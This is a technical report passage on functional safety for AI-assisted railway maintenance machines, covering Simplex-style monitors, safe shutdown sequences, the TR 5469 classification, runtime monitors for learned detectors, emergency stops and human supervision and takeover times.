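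Machines can also respond in stages. The supervisor software in *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) first slows the robot and brakes only if the situation gets worse or the robot loses track of its position. For the ballast plough, slowing from 20 to 10 km/h halves the warning distance it needs, so an uncertain detection 12 m ahead does not have to stop the work.

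Raising the alarm threshold until the complaints stop is a much worse solution. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that this can hide declining safety, because the number of interventions falls whether or not the machine is safer.

### Letting a monitor use the model's output

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tries to make monitors less cautious by giving them more information. It starts from Perception Simplex, an earlier system for self-driving cars that pairs a learned driving model with a conventional obstacle detector based on a laser scanner. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the software. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.2 m, for example, detection at 30 m would be guaranteed only for obstacles at least half a metre high. The guarantee lets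 engineers calculate a maximum safe speed. But the monitor doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

The learned model detects where the lanes are, but monitors are not normally allowed to use a model's output. A monitor is meant to catch the model's errors, and if it relies on the model for information, a single error can disable both. Bansal and colleagues cite the main functional safety standard for cars and a software standard for aircraft as prohibiting this.

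Bansal and colleagues let a monitor use another function's output only if neither that function nor the monitored one depends on the other, directly or indirectly. Engineers check this on a diagram with arrows showing which function depends on which. A monitor for obstacle detection can use the output of lane detection, because neither function uses the other's result. It can't use the output of a function that prepares data for the obstacle detector, because a fault there could cause errors in both the detector and its monitor. Functions that use the detector's output, such as route planning, would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover, so Bansal and colleagues exclude them for now.

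When it has lane information, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. The team simulated ten runs of each combination in the table and made the learned model miss the obstacle in every run.

| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near own lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
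| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be chance, but with ten runs the true completion rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either monitor and 10.5 seconds with the model alone.

In a separate simulator, the team tested communication in the other direction, with the monitor sending the obstacle's location to the route planner. The planner found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The team did not test both directions in one system.

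The extra information adds risk if lane detection and obstacle detection fail at the same time. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a lane fault leads to a dangerous action, *f*<sub>2</sub> the same probability for an unmonitored obstacle fault, and *f*<sub>3</sub> the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. When both functions have failed, the probability of a dangerous action is *f*<sub>1</sub> with Perception Simplex and *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> with the new design. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but with invented values of *f*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, *f*<sub>2</sub> = 0.9 and *f*<sub>3</sub> = 0.5, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.56.

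How often both fail together therefore matters a great deal, and the independence condition does not determine it. Two functions can have no arrows between them and still use the same camera. In the experiment, both results came from the same neural network, and low sun could plausibly disrupt both at once. The tests also assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection.

A railway may be able to get much of the benefit without using a learned model's output. Unlike a car, a rail vehicle doesn't need to detect its lane, because the track and the setting of the points fix its path. A monitor could use a verified track map and the state of the points to decide whether an object is in that path.

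### Why "off" is not always safe

Using "everything off" as the safe state is simple and needs no computer, but for some machines it creates a new hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no single response is safe for every robot, since one that is balancing or carrying a load can cause harm by stopping immediately.

If a tamper loses power with its tines in the ballast, it is stationary, but it can't clear the line without dragging the tines through the track.

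An arm that extends over the neighbouring track is worse, because other trains may still be running there. A train at 160 km/h travels 44 m every second and, even braking at 1 m/s², needs almost a kilometre to stop. If the arm takes 8 seconds to fold, the train travels 356 m in that time, so a sensor on the machine would have to detect the train from at least that far away. A mechanical stop that keeps the arm away from the neighbouring track is much better, and crews can remove it when that track is closed to trains.

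A vehicle stranded on a running line blocks other traffic, and the people who come to recover it have to work on the track. If a spraying train's weed-detection computer develops a fault, the safe state is therefore to close the nozzles and let the train drive on to a suitable place. A brake fault needs a different response.

### Retract, lock and then stop

For a moving vehicle with a tool in the ballast, a typical shutdown follows this order:

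1. The controller rejects new requests from the model and ends the current working movement.
2. The hydraulics lift the tool until a position switch confirms that it is clear of the track.
3. A mechanical lock engages, and another switch confirms that the lock is holding.
4. The vehicle brakes to a halt, and the controller turns off the hydraulic power.

The lock has to take the load before the pump stops, because a raised tool can sink under its own weight once the hydraulic pressure falls. A tamper that works while standing still needs a different order, with the brakes staying on until the tines are up and locked.

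Each step also needs a time limit and an alternative. If the pump has failed, an accumulator (a tank that stores oil under pressure) can lift the tool once more. Moving a piston with an effective area of 40 cm² through half a metre takes 2 litres of oil, so the accumulator must always hold at least that much at sufficient pressure. The controller should check this before it lets the tool go down. If the tool still doesn't rise, the vehicle should brake and stay put, and the crew will need a hand pump.

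The sequence is wrong for some emergencies. If a person is on the track ahead, the vehicle must brake immediately, even with the tool in the ballast. (In the Arizona accident, the lowered tines finally stopped the tamper.) If a person is caught beside the tool, lifting it could crush them, so the tool should stop where it is. The controller has to choose its response according to which condition has failed, and engineers have to decide in advance which condition takes priority when several fail together.

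After a shutdown, the working function should stay off until someone has found the cause. The robot supervisor with the staged response, for example, does not resume normal driving by itself after it has braked or lost its position. When the crew restarts a tamper, the controller should treat the tines' position as unknown and keep the brakes on until the switches confirm it.

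## Learned models that perform the safety function

An interlock can block a weed detector's mistakes because the interlock uses separate information, such as a map or a wheel sensor. The condition "no person in the zone" is harder to check this way. If a learned model is the only part of the machine that can recognise a person, its errors become errors in the safety function. The Simplex architecture does not remove this problem, because its decision module also has to detect the person.

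### Why designers want cameras

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits. It does not identify the object, so the machine stops for a bush or a signal post in the protected zone just as it does for a worker. This causes little trouble in a factory, where staff can keep the zone around a press empty, but a railway has posts and plants along its whole length. If a machine working at 5 km/h meets one in its zone every 200 m, it stops 25 times an hour. Engineers can shrink the zone to exclude the posts and bushes, but the scanner then detects workers only when they are closer to the tool.

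A model trained on pictures of people can ignore a bush and stop the machine for a worker. This is the main reason for using one, and it depends on the model correctly distinguishing the two.

### Why a person detector has no integrity level

A supplier can truthfully advertise a SIL rating for a camera or computer, but the rating does not cover the trained network that decides whether a picture contains a person. ISO/IEC TR 5469, mentioned earlier, makes the same distinction, as does its identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Engineers can use existing standards to review the program libraries that run a neural network, but reviewing the network itself is difficult.

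Learned models lack a specification, as described earlier, and developers also cannot separate one countermeasure from another. In ordinary safety software, each hazard has its own countermeasure, which testers can check alone. But if developers add 500 pictures of kneeling workers to a network's training set, the training changes the same numbers that the network uses to recognise standing workers. Fixing one weakness may create another, so developers have to test everything again.

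Code coverage is also a poor measure of testing progress for neural networks. The branches of an ordinary program correspond roughly to its requirements, so testers can measure progress by how many branches their tests have run. A single image runs through every layer of a typical neural network, but that test shows almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

Better accuracy is a sign of quality but is generally not enough to ensure the required safety properties, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469. Nemko, a testing company, notes that TR 5469 has no specific quantitative mapping from AI to safety integrity levels (SILs), so a developer cannot use it to convert a detection rate into a SIL. Proving a very low failure rate by testing alone would take an impractical number of hours.

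### The classification in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a model that detects a worker and stops the tines
- a conventional safety function that guards a machine controlled by AI, such as the nozzle interlock
- AI that helps engineers to develop a safety function.

It then sorts applications by usage level, which depends on how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples in this table apply the levels to maintenance machines and do not come from TR 5469.

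| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make automated decisions | A person detector that stops the tines |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions | A model that reports a dirty scanner window |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model that helps to write the shut-off program |
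| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A model that sorts test pictures |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A weed detector whose requests pass through an interlock |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model that counts plants for a database |

A weed detector that requests more spraying beside streams fits level C rather than level D, even though the location interlock can override its requests. ISO/IEC give, as an example of level C, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and this detector makes the interlock act more often.

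The second part of the classification concerns the technology. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but extra methods can fill the gap. In Class III, no known methods can fill it. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand can be in Class I, and the green threshold on the Certis trains would probably qualify. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III.

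At levels A1 to C, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" for a Class II model. Its table uses the same phrase for a model that stops a tool and one with only an indirect effect, so developers and assessors have to work out the difference. At these levels, it also allows learning only during development, so a person detector that kept learning in use would be outside the scheme. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class.

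TR 5469 is more specific about data. It links the test pictures to the hazard analysis through four questions, which look like this for a tamper:

1. Does the data include every dangerous scenario in the analysis, such as a worker kneeling beside the tines?
2. Does it cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, including clothing, posture, weather and light?
3. Are there enough pictures of each situation, and are they diverse enough?
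4. Does the result stay the same when the picture changes in a way that a person would ignore?

A developer who can answer yes to all four questions has a reasonable case for Class II. The second question is the hardest, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a worker's appearance can vary.

### The successor, TS 22440

TR 5469 is a technical report, which sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. Some established functional safety standards forbid AI, and most others do not address it. BSI, the British standards body, argues in one proposal that this gap makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. Its related *New Work Item Proposal* describes TS 22440, a follow-up series to TR 5469 that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing.

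The series keeps the three uses of AI described in TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance, and Part 3 examples of application.

Voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 10, 2026, according to the IEC, or a day later according to ISO. A committee draft goes to national standards bodies for comment, and its text can still change afterwards. The public records for the other two parts are older. ISO registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. DIN, the German standards institute, lists both parts as projects that began in February 2025 but doesn't give their stage. Both have probably advanced, because it would be odd to vote on Part 3's examples long before the requirements they illustrate. A manufacturer who designs a person detector to the drafts should still expect to revise it.

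### False stops and voting

A person detector must also avoid stopping the machine when nobody is there. If a camera delivers 10 frames a second, the model processes 36,000 frames an hour. A false detection in one frame out of 10,000 would then cause 3.6 false stops an hour. If the crew needs two minutes to check the area and restart after each stop, the machine loses 12% of its working time.

The usual remedy is voting, in which the controller stops the machine only if several frames produce a detection. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three false detections in a row would be 0.0001³, or one in a trillion, and the machine would make one false stop in about 28 million hours.

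Errors in neighbouring frames are correlated because the frames show nearly the same scene. An orange marker post that looks like a worker in one frame usually still looks like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose a false detection has a four-in-five chance of recurring in the next frame. The 3.6 false frames an hour then occur in runs that average five frames, and nearly two-thirds of the runs last at least three.

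| Frames needed to stop | Time between false stops, independent errors | Time between false stops, clustered errors | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17 minutes | 1.4 hours | None |
| Two out of three | 1,400 hours | 1.7 hours | At least 0.1 s |
| Three in a row | 28 million hours | 2.2 hours | At least 0.2 s |

When errors cluster, three-frame voting reduces false stops by only about a third. The four-out-of-five figure is invented, so developers need to use recordings from the machine to measure how long errors last.

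Voting also makes the machine slower to stop for a real person. At 10 km/h, it travels another 0.56 m in 0.2 seconds, which engineers must add to the warning distance. A strict rule can also miss the person entirely. If a worker half hidden by a post is detected only in every second frame, the three-in-a-row rule never stops the machine, but a two-out-of-three rule does.

A second sensor of a different kind would help more than extra frames. The marker post has no body heat, so a thermal camera is unlikely to mistake it for a person. But if the machine stops only when both sensors agree, it won't stop for a worker whom either one misses.

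### Monitors for unfamiliar images and low confidence

Engineers can also add a monitor that rejects the model's result when it looks unreliable. When the monitor rejects a result, the machine treats the zone as occupied. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts such monitors into three categories.

An operating-limits monitor checks conditions such as speed, position and weather against the system's stated limits. It mostly uses written rules and other sensors, so engineers can verify it with ordinary methods.

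An out-of-distribution monitor compares the picture with the training pictures. For example, it might reject a picture that is much darker than any of them.

An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs of an error. The simplest version rejects detections with a low confidence score. Others compare the internal values with those recorded during correct detections, estimate the uncertainty separately, or look for inconsistencies, such as an object that vanishes between frames.

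Dario and colleagues tested one monitor from each category on aircraft landings. They trained a small YOLO network to find the runway in artificial pictures, using 6,410 pictures of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. They never split pictures of the same runway between the training and validation sets, because these were too alike to count as separate evidence. Neighbouring frames from a track camera are also too alike to count separately.

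The operating-limits monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each picture, including its brightness and number of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared values near the network's output with the ranges seen in correct detections.

The percentages in the first three columns refer to all the test pictures. The last column follows from the others.

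| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and each contributed, which supports combining categories. But they rejected 41% of all pictures, and the model was still wrong on 17.7% of those they accepted. Rejecting 41% of the pictures at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all pictures, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors on these pictures.

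The test was strict in requiring an overlap of at least 70% between the detected and the real runway. A machine that only has to stop for a person does not need to locate the person that precisely, so a person detector might make fewer errors that matter.

The out-of-distribution monitor did much better when the team damaged the pictures. With medium defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42.1% of the pictures and the monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture. Rejecting everything could be the right response on a tamper whose camera has lost focus. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the pictures, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of the pictures. A dirty lens might produce pictures more like these.

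The out-of-model-scope monitor missed most of the network's errors on some damaged pictures. The network was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures with the heaviest noise, and the monitor caught errors on 4.7%. The monitor relies on values from the same network, so whatever disrupts the network can also disrupt the monitor.

Such monitors can often reject normal pictures. A monitor that checks four properties, and rejects the most extreme 1% of normal pictures on each, can reject up to 4% of them in total. At 10 frames a second, a 4% rate means one rejection every 2.5 seconds on average, so the controller would have to wait for several rejections before stopping the machine. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

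### What the monitors miss

The most dangerous error for a maintenance machine is failing to detect a person in a normal-looking picture. The light is good, the speed is within limits and the picture resembles the training data, so the first two monitors do not reject it.

The third may not catch a worker whom a person detector misses entirely. In the landing experiment, it used values belonging to each box that the network drew, so if the detector draws no box around the worker, there is no low-confidence box to reject. An empty result from a runway detector is suspicious because a landing aircraft always has a runway in front of it, but an empty result from a person detector beside a tamper is normal.

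Some methods partly close this gap. A consistency check can flag a worker who was detected a moment ago and has since disappeared, but not one the model never detected. Dario and colleagues also mention research on monitors meant to detect missed traffic signs. These monitors are learned models too, so a developer who uses one has to justify a second model.

### Warning the operator or stopping the machine

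A device that only warns an operator can tolerate more errors than one that stops the machine, because a false warning takes a glance to check while a false stop delays work by minutes. *John Deere Explains SmartDetect* (Gribbins, 2026) covers John Deere's AI camera system, which helps construction equipment operators notice hazards. John Deere compares the system with a standard reversing camera, which is sensible for a warning device but does not give a performance level.

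If the camera supplements protection that is already sufficient, it could fall under usage level C, which includes AI that reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. That changes if the railway withdraws a lookout because the machine has a camera, since people then depend on the same software for protection.

A warning also works only if the operator responds. The tamper operator in the Arizona accident panicked, so another alarm might not have saved the worker, but an automatic stop could have.

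Laser scanners and light curtains already stop machines automatically, but none of the maintenance machines described so far appears to rely on a learned model to stop for a person. A railway offered a machine that does should ask for a certificate that names the performance level, the standard and the whole function, from the camera to the brake or valve. A certificate that covers only the computer, or only a stop button that the model triggers, is not enough.

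### Whether learned models belong in safety functions

The main argument for keeping learned models out of the safety function is that their safety is hard to show. Engineers have no finished standard to design to, cannot trace a detection back to a requirement and cannot rely on monitors to catch missed detections. They also have to assess safety again each time the model is retrained. EU law can require an outside assessment for a safety component that uses machine learning. A scanner with a known failure rate is already available as an alternative.

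Conventional sensors miss people too. A typical safety scanner covers one flat plane, so one mounted 30 cm above the ballast does not detect someone lying below the beam. Comparing a model with a conventional sensor is also often unfair to the model, because many machines have no automatic person detection. In the accidents described earlier, the machines relied on operators who did not see the worker or did not stop in time. A model that missed one person in 50 might have prevented most of those accidents.

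This is a good argument for adding a model, but a weaker one for relying on it. An engineer can state the scanner's blind spot in advance, test it with an object of known size and put up a barrier where needed, but cannot mark a neural network's blind spots on a plan. The scanner's misses are therefore more predictable, though it may not miss fewer people.

How often the machine fails to stop for a person depends on how designers connect the scanner and the model. Suppose the scanner misses one approach in 1,000, the model misses one in 50, and their misses are independent. If either can stop the machine on its own, the machine fails to stop only when both miss the person, which happens one time in 50,000. If the model can cancel the scanner's stop because it has classified the person as a bush, the machine fails to stop about one time in 48.

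The first arrangement is clearly safer, and under TR 5469 a model that can only add stops could fall under level C. But the scanner still triggers a stop for every post and bush. Removing those 25 stops an hour requires a model that can override the scanner, which puts the model at level A1.

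## Human supervision, override and emergency stop

Fraunhofer IPM describes spraying trains on which specialists triggered the nozzles by hand. If they lost attention for a moment, they missed a weed. With automatic detection, the person aboard supervises instead, and the machine keeps working until that person stops it, so a lapse in attention lets a fault continue. Such lapses are also more likely because the supervisor has much less to do.

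### What a supervisor has time to do

Suppose a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a fault and press a button. At 50 km/h, the train travels 20.8 m in that time. If the valves and pipes take another second to respond, the train travels about 35 m in total before the spray stops.

This is too slow to veto individual sprays. If the software divides the track into eight strips and one-metre lengths, it makes about 111 decisions every second, one for each rectangle, which is too many for a person to read. But the supervisor can end a faulty run. If a fault opens every nozzle, stopping the spray after 35 m is far better than letting it continue to the next station.

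| Speed | Example | Distance in 1.5 s | Distance in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h | Rotary snowplough | 1.3 m | 8.3 m |
| 10 km/h | Top working speed of Envu's quad | 4.2 m | 28 m |
| 50 km/h | Spraying train | 20.8 m | 139 m |
| 100 km/h | Highest speed for Fraunhofer IPM's first detection system | 41.7 m | 278 m |

The time a supervisor takes to notice a fault matters more than the time taken to press the button. If the supervisor needs five minutes to realise that the train is spraying bare ballast, the train covers 4.2 km in that time.

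With a slow or stationary tool, a person can approve each action. On a tamper, the operator has to approve the action before the tines go down, because the squeeze is too short to interrupt.

### Forms of override

Manufacturers use "human override" for several arrangements that give a person very different amounts of control. Asking what the machine does if the person does nothing helps distinguish them.

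| Form | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming each action | Approves a movement before it starts | The tool stays still |
| Vetoing within a time window | Cancels a planned movement | The tool moves when the time runs out |
| Enabling a mode | Switches automatic work on for a stretch of track | The working function stays off |
| Overriding manually | Takes over the controls | Automatic work continues |
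| Stopping in an emergency | Presses a stop button | The machine keeps running |

Confirmation and veto can look almost the same on a screen, but if the operator is distracted or the screen freezes, a machine that needs confirmation waits, while one that allows a veto goes ahead.

The operator also needs enough time to veto an action. A crack-sealing robot moving at 5 mph travels 11 m in five seconds, so it has to find each crack at least 11 m ahead to give its operator five seconds to respond. If the cracks are 2 m apart, the operator has less than a second for each one, so the robot would have to slow down or let the operator veto whole stretches.

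Enabling a mode gives the machine permission for many actions at once. The permission should therefore have limits, such as a stretch of track and a maximum speed, and it should expire at the end of the stretch.

Manual override can accidentally remove protection. If a supervisor opens a nozzle by hand, their request should replace the model's in the permission logic, but the conditions for speed, location and people should still apply. Otherwise the machine is least protected when someone has taken over because of a problem.

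### Stop categories and emergency stops

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop and category 1 as a controlled one.

- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators immediately. It suits a herbicide valve that a spring closes.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it. It suits a tool that must rise and lock before the hydraulics shut down.
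- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. A tamper could use it to pause between sleepers.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. *Stop Categories*, an online guide, explains that leaving the power on exposes people to further hazards. A category 1 stop depends on the controller that carries it out, so a separate timer should cut the power if the stop takes too long.

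ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be available in every operating mode and to take priority over all other commands. The button stays in after someone presses it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an older edition, lists a red button on a yellow background and components that can withstand vibration, dust and moisture. Eaton recommends an emergency stop at every operating station and anywhere else people may need one. On a tamper, that would include the cab and both sides of the machine near the tines.

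On a train, the designer also has to decide what each button stops. A button that closes the nozzles can let the train keep moving, but a button beside a tool that moves with the train has to stop both the tool and the train. The labels should distinguish the two kinds of button.

An emergency stop is a backup rather than a main way of reducing risk, as Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains. In the Arizona accident, for example, the tamper operator never pressed his emergency stop.

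A hold-to-run control lets the machine move only while the operator holds it, so an emergency stop needs no extra action. This works well if a frightened operator lets go, but some people grip harder. Three-position switches allow movement only in the middle position, so the machine stops whether the operator releases the switch or squeezes it fully. These switches can detect a hand on the control but not whether the operator is watching the tool.

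### A stop path outside the model's computer

The emergency stop must work without the computer that runs the model, because otherwise a frozen computer can disable both the automatic control and the stop. The button should cut the power to the valves through its own circuit, or trigger the separate safety controller that raises the tool. The model's computer should still receive a signal when someone presses the button, so that it can discard its waiting commands. A "stop" symbol on the operator's touchscreen is fine for an ordinary pause but should not be the only emergency stop.

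European railways separate the functions similarly for self-driving trains. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA, 2024) specifies that automatic train operation is not a safety-critical system. Any safety requirements arising from it are assigned to other systems, such as ETCS, the European system that supervises a train's speed and can brake it.

A railway can check the stop circuit by tracing it on the wiring diagram from the button to the valve or brake. If the circuit passes through the computer running the model, the machine needs a different one.

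### Remote supervision and loss of the link

Transmission delays lengthen a remote supervisor's response time. If the picture arrives 0.4 seconds late and the stop command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the machine, a supervisor who reacts in 1.5 seconds has a total response time of 2 seconds. At 10 km/h, the machine travels 5.6 m in that time, instead of 4.2 m without the delays.

Video delay can increase markedly with resolution, according to research cited in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Nunoo, 2025). In Nunoo's own experiment, twenty participants supervised a simulated autonomous sprayer with two displays, one with graphical indicators only and one with indicators and video. They identified malfunctions more accurately with the video, but not significantly faster. The video was a recording, so the experiment did not include the delays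 and interruptions of a real link.

Camera position also affects what a remote supervisor can see. In *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Edet and Mann (2020) observed a sprayer operator who divided his attention between nine areas and looked ahead 39% of the time. A single forward camera would leave out much of what he watched. Sensors can also limit what a remote person can correct. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026) describes a trial of automatic train parking in which the perception system proposed what a signal was showing and a remote driver could give feedback. The report attributes a limitation in this feedback to the installed sensors.

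If the link fails, a stop command cannot reach the machine. The machine should therefore expect a regular "link working" message and go to its safe state when the messages stop. With a limit of half a second, it travels 1.4 m at 10 km/h before it reacts. A frozen picture is harder for the supervisor to notice, because an empty track looks much the same from one second to the next. Each picture needs a capture time, and the display should turn grey when the picture is too old. When the link returns, the machine should wait for a new command to start. (EU machinery law has its own requirements for supervising autonomous mobile machines.)

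### Fatigue and complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less carefully because it is usually right. If a spraying system has a serious fault once every 200 hours, a supervisor who works six-hour shifts will see one about every 33 shifts, so most of the supervisor's experience will suggest that checking is unnecessary.

There appear to be no published experiments on the supervisors of spraying trains, so the closest evidence comes from train drivers and tractor operators. Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019), in *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, had 32 professional train drivers work in a simulator for two hours. Drivers who worked with an intermediate level of automation became more tired than those who supervised highly automated trains from a control centre. The control-centre group, which had to drive trains remotely during disruptions,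 reported a higher workload.

The thesis *Remote Control of Automation* (Brandenburger, 2021) reports that intermediate automation combined with monotony made drivers worse at dealing with failures, while work that included remote control and recovery improved their performance. This suggests that monotony is a bigger problem than automation itself. The supervisor of a spraying train has a similarly monotonous job.

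In *Impact of Automation on Drivers' Performance in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Bashiri and Mann (2015) tested partial automation on a machine with a working tool. Thirty students with tractor experience used a simulator of a tractor pulling an air seeder, which blows seed and fertiliser into the soil. They had to correct faults such as a wrong seed rate with five levels of computer help, spending 12 minutes at each level.

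| What the computer did | Average reaction time | Average errors per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.04 s | 0.63 |
| Highlighted the fault | 2.25 s | 1.30 |
| Named the fault | 1.58 s | 1.13 |
| Suggested a correction | 1.46 s | 1.10 |
| Made the correction | 0.66 s | 0.03 |

According to the figures, people made nearly twice as many errors with partial help as with none, although the abstract states that errors decreased as automation increased. Errors almost disappeared only when the computer made the corrections itself. That result does not show that people supervise well, because they had nothing to correct and the test did not include the computer's own mistakes.

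### Takeover times

The assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic for many situations. In *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 43 train drivers to sound the horn when they saw a cube on or beside the track. The cubes appeared 800 m ahead in one of two simulators. Average reaction times ranged from 1.1 seconds for a large, bright cube at 160 km/h to 15.7 seconds for a small, dull one at 40 km/h.

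A 90 cm cube looks tiny from 800 m, so the longest reaction time, 15 seconds, may not apply to a worker standing nearby. But the drivers knew that cubes would appear and did not have to decide whether one was dangerous, so Cogan and colleagues expect slower reactions in real operation.

A clear warning removes much of the searching. In *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2022), 48 people who were not train drivers took over a simulated train after a week of training. They needed 3.0 seconds when the most urgent warning was only visual and 2.4 seconds when it included a beep. At 50 km/h, the difference is about 8 m of track. Adding a vibrating seat did not help significantly. The most urgent warning had the most detailed graphics, and people responded to it more slowly than to the simpler ones.

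Car drivers take a similar time. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports an average takeover reaction time of 3.12 seconds among 30 drivers in a simulator.

Whether three seconds is fast enough depends on the time budget, which is the time left before the situation becomes dangerous. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, links takeover time and time budget to the outcome of the takeover. The hydraulics on the ballast plough in the earlier example take two seconds to lift the blade. If a person takes three seconds to react, the plough needs 13.9 m of warning at 10 km/h, compared with 6.7 m when a sensor triggers the lift.

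A quick reaction can still fail. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator test in which a car's automatic steering reached its limit in a bend. The 32 drivers began to steer after 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, close to the reaction time assumed for the spraying train, but all of them left the lane. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers could not override the braking by pressing the accelerator. Sixteen of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a car manual, and at least nine of these failed, since only seven drivers succeeded in total. People who know about an override only from a manual may therefore be unable to use it in an emergency.

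### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person is mistaken about what the machine is doing by itself. For example, a supervisor might tap "pause" on the detection screen and believe spraying has stopped, when only the picture has frozen. A tamper operator might expect the pedal to release one movement when it releases a whole series.

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) reviews mode confusion on semi-automatic trains, which drive themselves while a driver watches from the cab. It attributes the confusion partly to unclear displays and poorly defined changes between modes, and notes that the confusion may contribute to trains passing stop signals or derailing. It also cites Dutch tests in which drivers intervened because they could not tell what the system was doing. Unnecessary interventions can also cause harm, for example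 if an operator stops a tamper with the track half lifted.

The remedy is to show the active mode permanently in one place and to confirm each change with a sound. The display should determine the mode from the actuators as well as the software. For example, "Spraying off" should appear only when the valves have closed and the flow meter reads zero.

### Whether a person in the loop makes the system safe

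When a supplier relies on human intervention to keep a machine safe, the person must be able to see a problem, notice it and act in time. In an invented example, a system issues 100 dangerous commands. The supervisor can see the danger from the cab in 60 cases, notices it in 48 of them and has time to act in 12. The other 88 commands go through, even though the supervisor is fairly attentive.

The supervisor is much more useful when the danger builds up slowly or the machine has no information about it. A person can see children beside a fence or feel the wind change, and a spraying system may have no sensor for either. At 50 km/h, a supervisor who sees the children from 200 m away has more than 14 seconds to switch the nozzles off. People are also good at working out what has gone wrong after a stop. *Automation in Railway* (2024) finds them indispensable even in a largely automated railway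 for their problem-solving, decision-making and diagnosis.

However, most of these experiments tested people with ordinary displays and little practice, and railways can improve both. Dressler and colleagues recommend training and better interface design, and warn that drivers who rarely drive by hand may lose the skill. Supervisors would therefore need regular practice in taking over, including with faults they do not expect.

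Railways can also limit how long people spend watching. The Dutch research suggests restricting automatic driving to set intervals, and Dressler and colleagues mention a tool to counter boredom when drivers use automatic driving for longer than ten minutes. A spraying shift lasts much longer, so two people could take turns at the screen. Railways could also give supervisors extra tasks. In TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, ten drivers completed two simulator runs, one of them with spoken questions about the task at fixed intervals. The questions changed how the drivers felt, but the study is too small to show that they would help a supervisor catch a rare fault.

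Reducing the supervisor's other work can also help. In Bashiri and Mann's experiment, people who saw a message naming the fault made 1.8 errors on average when they also steered, and 0.47 when the tractor steered itself. A supervisor who drives the vehicle, watches the track and checks the spraying may therefore benefit less from a good warning than one who only checks the spraying.

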